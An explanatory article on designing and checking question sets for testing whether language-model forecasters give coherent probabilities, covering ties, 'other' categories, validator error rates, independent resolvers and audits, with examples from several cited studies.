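Numeric ranges can easily overlap or leave gaps. "5% to 10%" and "10% to 15%" both include 10%, while "5% to 9%" and "10% to 14%" leave out values such as 9.5%. Ranges written as "at least 5% and less than 10%" and "at least 10% and less than 15%" avoid both problems, as long as the set also has open-ended ranges at the top and bottom.

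If a writer shortens "at least 5% and less than 10%" to "at least 5%", the range becomes a threshold. The probabilities for nested thresholds add up to the expected number of thresholds that the result reaches, which can be well above 1. For example, a forecaster can coherently give 80% to growth of at least 5%, 50% to at least 10% and 20% to at least 15%, although these probabilities sum to 1.5.

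### A shared title

At the World Blitz Chess Championship in December 2024, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were still tied after three sudden-death games in the final. They agreed to share the title, and the international chess federation accepted this. Polymarket's market on the event allowed only one winner.

Suppose that a forecaster had considered this possibility before the final. She gives Carlsen a 55% chance of winning alone, Nepomniachtchi a 40% chance, and a shared title 5%. Her answers depend on the tie rule:

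| If the players share the title | "Will Carlsen win?" | "Will Nepomniachtchi win?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions resolve Yes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Both questions resolve No | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Both questions are void | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Only the question about the player whose surname comes first in the alphabet resolves Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The alphabetical rule is arbitrary, but it makes the set a partition. Another solution is to ask whether each player will win *alone* and add a question about a shared title.

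Few people would have given a shared title even a 5% chance before the final, so the missing rule would hardly have affected forecasts made then, but it would have mattered during the sudden-death games. Suppose a forecaster then gave a shared title a 40% chance and each player a 30% chance of winning alone. Their probabilities for the two questions would add up to 1.40 if they assumed a shared title would resolve both Yes, and 0.60 if they assumed it would resolve both No.

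### Sets forecast one outcome at a time

In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) tested what happens when a system divides a set of outcomes among several language models. One experiment used 100 sets of two to four outcomes, on subjects such as elections, prizes and share prices. Each outcome went to one of four models as a separate question. The model saw neither the other outcomes nor any sign that its question belonged to a set.

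None of the 100 sets had probabilities that summed to 1. The totals ranged from 0.706 to 2.497, and most were above 1. Kotawala measures the violation as the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent ones. For m outcomes whose probabilities sum to s, this distance is |s − 1|/√m, unless shifting every probability equally to correct the total would make one negative.

Some of these sets are much easier to word than others. Three of them are about which league or conference will produce the champion in baseball, basketball and ice hockey. Each final pairs one team from each side, so the two outcomes exclude each other and cover every case except a season without a champion. The totals for these three sets were 1.034, 1.062 and 1.035.

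Of the eight sets with the largest departures, four are about the top score on an AI benchmark at the end of 2026, and two are about the field of a science prize. Their totals ran from 1.870 to 2.290. It is easy to turn a range of scores into a threshold by mistake, and a prize can go to work in more than one field. Half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, went to work on climate modelling, and the other half went to work on disordered materials and other complex systems.

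This pattern is a reason to read the wording of the outcomes, but it doesn't prove that the wording was bad. The results table gives only a short label for each set, without the wording of its outcomes. The sports sets may also have been easier because a model without information about the teams can assign 50% to each side.

The models might lean towards Yes. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the researchers asked five models for the probabilities of both Yes and No and averaged the two answers. For four of the five, this brought the stated probabilities closer to how often the events happened, which the researchers took as support for the view that models are overconfident about Yes. If a model adds 10 percentage points to each outcome, the probabilities of four outcomes that should total 1 will total 1.4, even when the wording is perfect.

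The same overestimation can hide an incomplete set of outcomes. If the omitted outcomes have a 30% chance and the model overestimates each of the three listed outcomes by 10 percentage points, its probabilities add up to 100%.

The total of a set's probabilities may not reveal that the set is missing an outcome. One of the 100 sets concerns the 2026 US Senate election in Pennsylvania, where neither seat is due for election until 2028. Unless one of the three outcomes covers a year with no election, all three questions will almost certainly resolve No, and a well-informed forecaster should give each a probability near zero. The models gave 0.45, 0.48 and 0.24. The total of 1.175 is only modestly above 1, which gives no sign that the set might lack its most likely outcome.

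### What "other" covers

Writers often complete a set by adding "other", which works only if people can tell what "other" covers. The largest departure in the experiment was for a set about the sector of the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026. Kotawala lists the outcomes as infrastructure, model labs, applications and other. The forecasts were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, so whichever model received "other" gave it at least 39%. A model that receives only the question about "other" doesn't have the list of excluded sectors unless the question includes it.

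A company that rents out computing power and also trains its own models could count under two sectors. If no AI startup goes public that year, it isn't clear whether "other" resolves Yes. But these ambiguities probably explain only part of the total of 2.50. If "other" excludes the named sectors, at most three questions can resolve Yes, and the total would be coherent only if the winning company were expected to fit two and a half sectors on average.

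The writer can remove most of the ambiguity by defining "other" as whatever the named outcomes leave:

> **Will the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 fall into the category "other"?**
>
> The largest launch is the one that raises the most money. The resolver puts the company that launched in the first of these categories that fits: (a) computing infrastructure; (b) developers of AI models; (c) AI applications. This question resolves Yes if none of them fits, or if no US AI startup goes public in 2026.

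The other three questions need the same list and ranking. The order of the categories prevents overlaps, and the last sentence covers a year without a launch. "Fits" is still vague, so one resolver should classify the company once and use that answer for all four questions. A full version would also need a rule for launches that raise the same amount.

The list of outcomes should stay fixed after the forecaster has answered. If the organisers of an election market later add a new candidate by name, "any other candidate" covers fewer people than before, and earlier and later forecasts no longer refer to the same set of outcomes.

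Showing the full list to the forecaster also makes the check easier to pass. Kotawala gave the models the same questions from 20 sets with and without information about the rest of the set. With that information, the average distance from coherence fell from 0.519 to 0.298. Coherence improved in sixteen sets, didn't change in one and got worse in three.

That information included the other outcomes, a reminder that the probabilities must sum to 1, and the other models' earlier forecasts. The improvement could therefore come from understanding the outcomes better or from adjusting the numbers to make them consistent. In a consistency test, the resolution criteria should list the other outcomes because they help define the question. They should leave out the reminder and the other models' forecasts, because a forecaster could use those to pass the test without understanding the outcomes better.

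### A total of 0.706

The lowest total in the experiment came from a set labelled "WHO PHEIC declarations 2026". A PHEIC, or public health emergency of international concern, is the World Health Organization's formal declaration of a global health emergency. Three different models gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.16, 0.44 and 0.11. The unrounded probabilities sum to 0.706.

Whether this is incoherent depends on the outcomes, and the label leaves several possibilities open:

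- **No declarations, one, or two or more:** These cover every case and exclude each other, so the forecasts should sum to 1.
- **Three named diseases:** The set leaves out a year with no declaration and a declaration for any other disease. A total of 0.706 could be an honest answer.
- **At least one, at least two, at least three:** These are nested thresholds, and their sum is the expected number of thresholds reached. The forecasts of 0.16, 0.44 and 0.11 couldn't all come from one coherent forecaster in that order, but the total of 0.706 would be no evidence against her.

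Kotawala treats the set as a partition, but a reader needs the three wordings to confirm this. Without them, the label and the total don't justify calling the shortfall incoherence.

Even if the set is complete, the total doesn't show that any of the three models was incoherent. Imagine three forecasters who each have probabilities that sum to 1:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
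| Forecaster 1 | **0.2** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.3 | **0.2** | 0.5 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.2** |

A system that takes the numbers in bold gets a total of 0.6. The combined forecast is incoherent and a trader could exploit it, but the forecasters only disagree with one another. Kotawala is mainly interested in this kind of failure. In a larger experiment with sets from Polymarket, each model's own forecasts were first adjusted to sum to 1, so any remaining incoherence came from mixing forecasts. The average distance was 0.118 with four different models and 0.058 in a smaller control that mixed separate runs of a single model.

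Wrongly believing that a set is complete can also make the forecasts worse if someone corrects them on that basis. The method Kotawala recommends spreads the error equally, here adding about 0.098 to each forecast to get roughly 0.26, 0.54 and 0.21. If the set is a real partition, this can only bring the forecasts closer to the true probabilities, measured by squared distance. If the set lacks an outcome with a 29% chance, the correction can push three accurate forecasts about 10 points too high.

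Kotawala acknowledges this danger and may have encountered it with the "or" questions from Paleka and colleagues. Correcting forecasts improved the Brier score for negations, "and" questions and partitions, but worsened it by 0.0027 for "or" questions. Kotawala attributes this to a small fraction of sets whose final answers didn't match the assumed "or" relation. The evidence is weak, since a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07).

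Kotawala classified a group of Polymarket markets as a partition if it had several candidates and exactly one market resolved Yes. As with pairs, past answers can't show that a set is a partition, so an incomplete set can get through. The rule would also exclude a chess final in which two markets resolved Yes, so the data would omit ties that forecasters should have considered.

Each event was also limited to eight markets. If larger events were left out, the limit causes no problem. But if a race with 20 candidates was cut down to eight, a forecaster's honest probabilities for those eight would usually add up to less than 1, even when the eventual winner was among them.

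### Using a language model to find the relations

Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, uses existing Kalshi markets rather than sets written for the benchmark. Its main evaluation covers 1,367 events with 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check each event for two kinds of structure.

In a chain of implications, such as a series of rising price thresholds, each outcome implies the next weaker one. The chain score is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the stronger outcome doesn't get a higher probability than the weaker one. If a forecaster gives 5%, 10%, 9% and 20% to four outcomes ordered from strongest to weakest, two of the three pairs are in order and the score is 2/3. Models' average scores across events ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

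The chain score doesn't depend on the size of a mistake, so a reversal from 10% to 9% counts as much as one from 90% to 10%. A forecaster who gives every threshold the same probability gets a perfect score.

The other structure is a set of mutually exclusive outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* also requires the set to be complete, so the event must resolve to exactly one of its outcomes. A model scores 1 on an event if its probabilities sum to 1, within an unspecified tolerance, and 0 otherwise. All 21 models had average scores between 0.993 and 0.996.

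These results look very different from Kotawala's 100 failures out of 100, but the tests also differ. In Prophet Arena, one model forecasts all the markets in an event together, so it can make the numbers add up. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave probabilities that total exactly 100%. GPT-4o gave 70% to a Madrid win, 20% to a draw and 10% to an Al Hilal win, while Gemini gave 79%, 13% and 8%.

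The models also see the current market prices, which were about 74%, 15% and 14% for that match. Prices for different thresholds are usually in the right order already, so a model that stays close to them will get much of their consistency. A high score therefore shows that a model can produce a coherent list of forecasts, but it is little evidence of whether the model would give the same probabilities if it saw one question at a time.

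The description of the two scores mentions no human check of the relations that Gemini found. In the same work, people graded the reasoning behind 170 forecasts, but this was to validate a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which scores the quality of reasoning. Agreement between people and Claude on that task is not evidence that Gemini can recognise a complete set of outcomes.

A wrongly detected set could raise or lower a model's exclusive score. If Gemini accepts an incomplete list as complete, a careful model that leaves some probability for an unlisted winner fails, while a model that automatically makes every list sum to 100% passes. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest exclusive score, 0.996, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst in the main evaluation and higher than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

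The narrow range of the exclusive scores is also a little suspicious, because models of very different quality all failed on between 0.4% and 0.7% of the sets. They may all make occasional arithmetic slips, or nearly every model may have failed on the same few events because the detected sets weren't partitions. Listing the events each model failed would help to separate these explanations, since arithmetic slips should mostly fall on different events, while a badly detected set should make many models fail on the same one.

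## Checking generated question sets before they are scored

Careful wording prevents many invalid question sets, but a tester who has a language model write thousands of sets still has to find the invalid ones. Programmers have the same problem with metamorphic testing, which they use when nobody knows what a program's correct output is. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and report a bug if they don't see that effect. Fluri and colleagues describe consistency checks as a form of metamorphic testing.

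When the software handles language, the error can be in the tester's change to the input. Suppose a tester replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" in the review "The chair feels cheap" and expects a program that rates opinions to give both versions the same rating. The program correctly rates the first version negative and the second positive, but the tester records a bug.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that testers who use rules with exceptions could have people vet the violations. But vetting only the violations would leave in the invalid sets that the forecaster happened to pass. It is better to check every set before anyone sees a forecast, in this order:

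| Step | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check each question alone | A title that contradicts its body, undefined terms, a missing deadline | Two clear questions that don't match |
| 2. Compare the criteria field by field | Different thresholds, dates, sources or default rules | Cases that neither body mentions |
| 3. Search for a counterexample | Cancellations, ties, partial events | Cases that the searcher doesn't think of |
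| 4. Have independent resolvers answer every question on invented outcomes | Clauses that readers interpret differently, default rules that point the wrong way | Misreadings that all the resolvers share |
| 5. Send doubtful sets to people | Mistakes that models made in the earlier steps | Faults in sets that nobody doubted |
| 6. Audit a random sample of the accepted sets | A high rate of remaining faults | Rare faults, and faults that the auditors overlook too |

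A set that fails can go back to its writer, but the repaired version should start again at step 1, because a repair can introduce a new mismatch.

### Checking each question alone

Paleka and colleagues have GPT-4o check whether a question's title agrees with its body, whether the criteria are clear and precise, and whether the question is about real events. Of the more than 500 questions they collected from Metaculus and Manifold, 242 passed. They developed this check by reviewing questions themselves, using a feedback form with fields for ambiguities, uncovered edge cases, and criteria that were wrong or too specific.

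Removing bad questions early saves work, because one ambiguous question can invalidate most of the sets that contain it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* looked for logical links among 305 political markets on Polymarket that ended on the day of the 2024 US election. Eight of these markets appeared in about 2,400 pairs, and 1,469 of those pairs (around 60%) were invalid, largely because the markets themselves were ambiguous.

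A question can pass this step and still be unclear. The Indian crop question, with its two definitions of a successful season, was among the 221 news-based questions that passed validation. GPT-4o wrote 4,763 variations of those 221, and all but one reached the next stage. The variations may have kept the sound format of their templates, or GPT-4o may be lenient when it checks its own text, and the high pass rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

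### Searching for a case that breaks the relation

The second step is the field-by-field comparison described earlier. A model can copy the event, threshold, dates, source and default rule from each question's body into a table, and a person or a program can compare the entries.

A similarity score for the two texts can't replace this comparison. Gebele and Matthes used such scores to search more than 100,000 events for matching markets. Pairs of equivalent markets scored highest, but pairs in which one market only implies the other scored almost as high. The scores helped to find candidates, and a language model then had to compare the rules.

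For the third step, take a question about a new metro line and its intended negation:

> **P: Will the city's new metro line open by 30 June?** Resolves Yes if the line carries passengers by 30 June, and No otherwise.
>
> **N: Will the city postpone the opening of its new metro line beyond 30 June?** Resolves Yes if, by 30 June, the city announces a later opening date, and No otherwise.

Both questions are fairly clear on their own. Comparing them shows that P depends on passengers and N on an announcement, which is a reason to suspect a mismatch. A counterexample proves the mismatch, because both questions resolve No if the city cancels the line in May.

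It helps to ask for a specific forbidden result, such as "Describe a course of events in which both questions resolve No", and then separately for one in which both resolve Yes. A model asked only whether N is the negation of P can answer from the titles. In an and/or set, the four questions have 16 possible combinations of Yes and No answers, and only 4 are allowed. For each of the four combinations of answers to P and Q, the searcher can ask whether either compound question could resolve differently from what the logic requires.

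A failed search doesn't prove that the relation holds, and even experts can state a relation too strongly. In the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket resolved its market on Donald Trump by the results news networks announced, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes write that every case in which Trump is inaugurated is also one in which the networks call the race for him. Their footnote gives a counterexample, in which the networks declare a candidate the loser but he later takes office. They describe buying Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi as covering every outcome, but in the footnote's case both bets would lose.

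The searcher can also report a false counterexample by proposing an impossible outcome or misreading a rule. A counterexample should therefore include the clause that produces each answer, so that someone else can check it.

### Answering the questions on invented outcomes

In the fourth step, someone writes short descriptions of how events might turn out, and independent resolvers answer each question as if those events had happened. Each resolver sees one question and one outcome at a time, and answers Yes, No, void or "can't tell". A program then compares the answers with the combinations that the relation allows. For the metro pair, the results might look like this:

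| Invented outcome | P | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line opens on 12 June, as planned | Yes | No | Fits |
| In May, the city moves the opening to September, and keeps to that date | No | Yes | Fits |
| In May, the city cancels the line | No | No | Gap |
| In May, the city moves the opening to September, but then opens the line on 28 June after all | Yes | Yes | Overlap |
| Half of the stations open on 20 June, and the city says the rest will open in September | Yes | Resolvers disagree | Doubtful |

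The person or model searching for counterexamples knows how the questions are supposed to relate, and may read an unclear clause in whatever way makes them fit. A resolver who sees only N can't do this, and neither can the forecaster, since it also answers one question at a time.

The outcomes should be detailed enough to settle every clause. If the comparison in step 2 finds two different deadlines, at least one outcome should fall between them. A few ordinary outcomes are useful because a resolver who gets those wrong probably can't do the job. The wording of the outcomes shouldn't give away the answer. For example, "the city moves the opening to September" is better than "the city postpones the opening", which repeats the title of N and so doesn't make the resolver apply the rules.

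With eight outcomes and three resolvers, a pair of questions needs 48 short answers, so a thousand pairs need 48,000. A program can query a model that many times, but the work would be far too much for people.

Even a few resolver errors can make valid pairs look broken. If each resolver is wrong 5% of the time, using a single resolver across eight outcomes would produce at least one false gap or overlap in more than half of all valid negation pairs. Taking the majority answer of three resolvers would cut this to about 11% if their errors were independent. Reviewers should therefore check the clause behind an apparent gap before rejecting the set.

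### Resolvers that make the same mistakes

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several language models resolve questions better than one. Kota gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, the same search results for 1,189 resolved Kalshi questions and used them to determine whether each event had happened.

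Majority voting reduced errors only slightly because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Each model was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority answer was wrong 17% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been wrong only about 9% of the time. When the DeepSeek model made a mistake, Meta's Llama model made the same one in 77% of cases.

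In a second version of the experiment, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer. Accuracy fell from 83% to 76%, which Kota attributes to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident but wrong reasoning. Resolvers should therefore work separately, and a disagreement between them should lead to a review.

Kota also found that 97.87% of answers were correct on the 47% of questions where all three models agreed and were most confident. That implies an accuracy of roughly 70% on the rest. If this carries over to invented outcomes, unanimous and confident answers are reliable enough to accept for most purposes, and the others need human review.

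We can't use these figures to estimate how often resolvers will misread an invented outcome. Some errors in the experiment came from missing or misleading search results, and all three models saw the same results, so they could all be wrong at once. An invented outcome supplies the facts, which removes those errors. But the models can still misunderstand a clause in the same way and agree on a wrong answer.

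The experiment also shows how a resolver can make a sound pair look faulty. For 486 of the Kalshi markets, the data contained two questions about different outcomes of the same event. In 67 of these markets, the separate voters got one question right and the other wrong, despite working from the same evidence.

### Sending doubtful sets to people

People should review the question sets where resolvers disagreed, where a search found an unlikely or disputed counterexample, or where a question's body leaves an important field blank. But human reviewers also often disagree about whether one text follows from another.

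*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied a closely related task, deciding whether a document supports a statement. The study took 1,749 items with human labels from 14 existing datasets. Four language models answered every item, and other models judged the reasoning behind the answers that contradicted the human labels. For 344 items, about a fifth of the total, a model had contradicted the label for reasons that looked sound.

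Two people then reviewed each of these items and agreed on only 52.4% of them in the first round. After rechecking many of the disagreements, the researchers concluded that 117 of the 344 items had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the models had made a mistake on the other 68.

That agreement rate is low partly because the items were difficult, so reviewers would agree more often on a random sample. But a tester who sends only doubtful question sets to human reviewers is also selecting difficult cases and should expect frequent disagreement.

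Some of the ambiguities in these items are also common in resolution criteria. One item might depend on whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a statement of 1000. Others require background knowledge that the document doesn't contain, or use a phrase with two meanings. If two careful reviewers still disagree about a clause in a question set after discussing it, the tester should reword or drop the set, since forecasters will probably disagree too.

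The reviewers in that study judged the models' reasoning, and a convincing but wrong explanation could have swayed them. Reviewers of question sets are less likely to be misled if they first answer using only the questions and the disputed outcome, and see a model's explanation afterward. They should also say how each question would resolve before they judge the relation, since "P resolves No because nobody rode the train" is easier to check than "valid".

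Seo and colleagues report about four minutes per item. If 200 of 1,000 question sets need two reviewers, and each reviewer spends four minutes per set, the reviews will take about 27 hours in total.

This approach can't find a fault that the models and the original label share. Items on which all four models agreed with the label never reached the reviewers, so 159 is a minimum for the number of ambiguous items. Question sets that pass every automatic step can also contain undetected faults, so some of them need an audit.

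### What a validator's error rates mean

A validator can make two kinds of mistakes: it can accept an invalid set or reject a valid one. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sets, of which 100 are invalid. The validator catches 80% of the invalid sets and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid sets** | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| **Invalid sets** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
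| **Total** | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The share of invalid sets falls from 10% to 2.4% (20 of 830). More than half of the rejected sets were fine.

The share of accepted sets that are invalid depends heavily on how many invalid sets the writer produces. If 300 of the 1,000 sets are invalid, the same validator accepts 60 of them and 630 valid ones, so 8.7% of the accepted sets are invalid.

Searching for violations also raises the starting share of invalid sets. In one chess experiment, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures by searching for positions that made the engine inconsistent as by using random positions. The rules of chess guaranteed the relation being tested, so every large discrepancy was a real error. Paleka and colleagues suggest that future tests could use an opponent that picks checks it expects the forecaster to fail. With questions written in ordinary language,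 such an opponent would also pick many invalid sets, because even a coherent forecaster fails those.

Published error rates for such checks are scarce and easy to misread. Paleka and colleagues use a model call to reject ill-formed sets, but they don't report its error rate or how many sets it rejected, so we can't estimate from their description how many invalid sets remained.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* reports that its model correctly listed the possible answers for 81.45% of the markets tested, or 79% if malformed answers count as failures. All of these markets were supposed to be valid partitions, so a model that called every list of questions a partition would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures how often the model fails to recognise a valid set, but not how often it accepts an invalid one.

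The researchers noticed that long lists caused many of the failures, so they kept the four most traded conditions in each market and merged the rest into a single "other". This makes the task easier, but a validator that did the same would miss overlaps between the merged conditions.

### A rate below 2%

Gebele and Matthes report that the last stage of their matching process, in which a language model compares the rules, brings the false-positive rate below 2%. They don't state what this is a percentage of, and the two likely readings lead to very different conclusions.

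The error figure could be the share of accepted matches that are wrong. In that case, fewer than about 260 of the 13,130 links between markets, counting both equivalences and one-way implications, would be wrong.

The "below 2%" figure could also be the share of unrelated pairs wrongly accepted, which is what "false-positive rate" usually means. They looked up the 20 most similar markets for each of roughly 100,000 events, which gives at least a million pairs. Wrongly accepting 2% of those would produce about 20,000 false matches, more than all the links they found. On this reading, the true rate would have to be far below 2% for the results to be any good, and the reported figure would be of little use in deciding whether to trust a match.

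In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, researchers had a model examine 46,360 pairs of election markets, then used a program to check which of its answers met their strict definition of dependence. Of the 374 pairs that did, only 13 passed a check by hand. The process had wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of the unsuitable pairs, but dependent pairs were so rare that more than 96% of the pairs it accepted were wrong. Many of the pairs rejected by hand had a weaker connection, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the election. In others, the model had confused the Senate with the House, or the popular vote with the electoral college. The exact numbers are uncertain, because 11 of the 13 pairs are of a type that supposedly accounted for only 4 of the 374.

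Generated sets are more likely to be valid before anyone checks them, because the writer was at least trying to make them valid. But the meaning of any error rate still depends on what it is a share of.

Agreement between raters is also easy to mistake for accuracy. Gebele and Matthes had one person label 1,000 pairs from the stage where the model compares rules, and reported an agreement of κ = 0.94. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At 0.94, the two raters disagreed on about 10 to 40 of the 1,000 pairs, depending on how common each answer was. Gebele and Matthes don't say who or what the second rater was, and it may have been the model. Agreement was almost perfect on another 1,000 pairs, but they point out that nearly all of those were obviously unrelated.

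High agreement can't reveal a fault that both raters miss, such as the mismatch between the New York temperature markets.

A tester can measure a validator's accuracy by giving it sets with known faults. For example, the tester could take 100 sets that people have confirmed as valid and break one clause in each, by moving a deadline, changing the source or copying a default rule without reversing it. If the validator rejects 80 of the broken sets, its true catch rate for such faults is probably between 71% and 87%. Running it on the original sets shows how often it rejects valid ones. The measured catch rate may overstate how well the validator catches real faults, because deliberate faults can be easier to spot than ones a writer overlooked.

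### Auditing the accepted sets

The final step is to have people thoroughly check a random sample of accepted sets. If a share p of all accepted sets is invalid, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 100 is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a clean audit of 100 sets is still compatible with 3% of all accepted sets being invalid, or about 25 sets out of 830.

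If an audit finds no faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty sets is roughly 3 divided by the number of sets checked. Getting that limit down to 1% therefore requires checking 300 sets without finding a fault. If auditors check 100 sets and find two faults, the limit is about 6%.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 830 accepted sets were invalid. An audit of 100 sets would most likely find two or three of these, but it would have about a 7% chance of finding none.

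The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every fault. If they notice only half, up to about 6% of sets could still be invalid after a clean audit of 100. Auditors should therefore search for counterexamples without knowing what the validator concluded. The tester can also mix in a few sets with known faults to see how many the auditors find.

An overall audit can also miss a problem in one type of question. Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets, 500 for each of ten checks. Auditing ten sets per check would give a sample of 100, but finding no invalid sets among the ten for one check would still be consistent with 26% of that check's sets being invalid. Conditional and compound sets merit more auditing than simple paraphrases because their resolution rules are harder to write.

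When an audit finds a fault, the tester should look for its cause before calculating the percentage of faulty sets. If the writing instructions tell the model to copy default rules into negations, hundreds of other sets probably have the same fault, and removing only the audited set would not fix them. The tester should correct the instructions, rewrite the affected sets and draw a new sample.

### One model in several roles

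In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o writes the question sets, validates them and is one of the forecasters, so the same oversight can pass through all three stages.

Suppose a model writes the metro pair without accounting for cancellation. It may make the same omission when it validates the pair. As a forecaster, it might then answer 0.7 for P and 0.3 for N, which gives a violation score of zero. A different forecaster gives 65% to the line opening on time, 25% to a postponement and 10% to a cancellation. Her honest answers of 0.65 and 0.25 have a score of about 0.012, so she fails the test, while the model passes because it left out cancellation.

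A second validator helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. In the example with 1,000 sets, a second validator with the same error rates but independent mistakes would cut the 20 remaining invalid sets to 4, but it would also reject another 81 valid ones. If it misses the same faults as the first, all 20 invalid sets remain.

Using a model from another developer should reduce the overlap, but it won't remove it. In Kota's experiment, the correlation between the errors of different developers' models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 that they failed on exactly the same questions. It may help more to give the second validator a different task, such as searching for a counterexample when the first only compares fields. Simple programs are useful for the same reason. A natural-sounding title won't affect a program that compares two dates,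 although the program can still read the wrong field.

The choice of validator can affect which forecaster ranks higher. When Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items, the specialised model MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. They sensibly excluded from this ranking the four models that had helped to find the bad items, but two of those four were also from OpenAI. If o1 tends to give the same answers as those two, part of its advantage could come from how the data was cleaned. Most of the change may still reflect better labels, since people made the final decisions.

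### What strict filters remove

Rejecting everything doubtful is the safest way to avoid invalid sets, but it changes what the test measures. Questions about treaties, corporate decisions or political crises take more judgement to resolve, so strict filters reject them more often than questions about sports results or published prices.

In the results from Kota, at least one of the three models disagreed with the others on 13% of sports questions and 24% of political ones. Suppose a tester builds sets of four questions and keeps a set only if the resolvers agree on all four. If disagreements were independent across questions, 57% of the sports sets would be kept but only 33% of the political sets. The final test would then have a larger share of sports questions than the tester intended, and a forecaster could do well on it while being incoherent about politics.

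Repairing a doubtful set is therefore better than discarding it when the repair is simple. The metro pair needs only a new body for N, written so that N resolves opposite to P. The tester should also publish how many sets each step rejected, by topic and type of check, so that readers can see what is missing.

To find out whether the filter changes the results, people can review a random sample of the rejected sets and recover the valid ones. In the earlier example, 90 of the 170 rejected sets were valid, so a modest sample would recover a useful number. The tester can then run the forecaster on the recovered sets. If the forecaster violates the checks much more often on these than on accepted sets of the same type, the filter has been removing the harder questions.

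## Finding out whether a flagged violation is the forecaster's error

Even careful filtering lets some invalid question sets through, and a forecaster can fail a valid set just because its answers vary between runs. A tester has to rule out both explanations before treating a flagged violation as evidence of incoherent beliefs.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) published examples that are useful for practising this. They wanted to know whether language models update their beliefs correctly as evidence arrives, and first checked whether the models' forecasts were coherent. They took events from ForecastBench, wrote related questions in a similar style, and gave these questions to Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B. They used ten scenarios for each of three checks: negation, paraphrase, and a series of six thresholds whose probabilities should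 never rise as the threshold gets harder to reach.

The models saw a one-line question without any resolution criteria and had to reply with a single number. Filbry and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random, to 0.7. They describe no repeated runs, and they counted any departure from coherence as a violation, however small. These are some of the forecasts from separate chats:

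| Model | Nvidia closes below $150 on any day in 2026 | Nvidia closes below $140 on any day in 2026 | China will "blockade or quarantine Taiwan" before 1 September 2026 | China will "NOT blockade or quarantine Taiwan" before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 80% | 90% | 35% | 88% |
| Gemma | 70% | 80% | 15% | 80% |

Qwen gave 20% and 90% for the Taiwan pair. It also gave Nvidia a 30% chance of closing below $140 and a 60% chance of closing below $130.

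The implication in the Nvidia pair is sound, since a share that closes below $140 has also closed below $150. "On any day" could mean "on at least one day" or "on every day", but the implication holds under both readings, and a forecaster has no reason to switch between them when only the number changes. Random variation is therefore the main alternative explanation to incoherent beliefs. The Taiwan pair is less clear, because a reader could apply "NOT" to the blockade alone.

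### Repeating the same wording

To measure random variation, the tester asks each question many times with identical wording, using a new chat each time. Suppose the answers to each Nvidia question have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The difference between one answer to each question then has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a 10-point reversal could easily occur even if the model's average answers to the two questions were the same. With 20 runs of each question, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 2.5 points. If the average for $140 is still 10 points higher, random variation is no longer a plausible explanation.

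The tester should leave the original answers out of these averages. The pair was flagged because those answers looked incoherent, so they probably contain more random error than a new pair of answers would.

A test with no tolerance is very sensitive to noise, especially with a long series of thresholds. Suppose a model's average answers to six thresholds are correctly ordered and 5 points apart, and each answer has a standard deviation of 5 points. Each neighbouring pair then has about a 24% chance of coming out in the wrong order, and at least one of the five pairs will do so in about three-quarters of series or more. In separate chats, the models that Filbry and colleagues tested violated almost every check in more than half the scenarios, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of this was noise.

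The threshold used by Paleka and colleagues would remove some of these violations. Gemma's forecasts for the Taiwan pair have a violation score of 0.004 and would pass. Gemini's forecasts for that pair score 0.079 and would fail. Both models would fail on Nvidia, with scores of 0.020 for Gemini and 0.013 for Gemma.

Random variation is still a weakness in a forecaster, because someone who asks only once has to rely on whichever answer comes up. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it won't correct a model that consistently rates $140 as more likely than $150. Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeated runs, because a model that always gives the same answer to one wording may give a different answer after a trivial edit.

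### Showing both questions together

Filbry and colleagues also asked the related questions one after another in the same chat. Violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. They conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but nothing keeps their beliefs consistent across chats.

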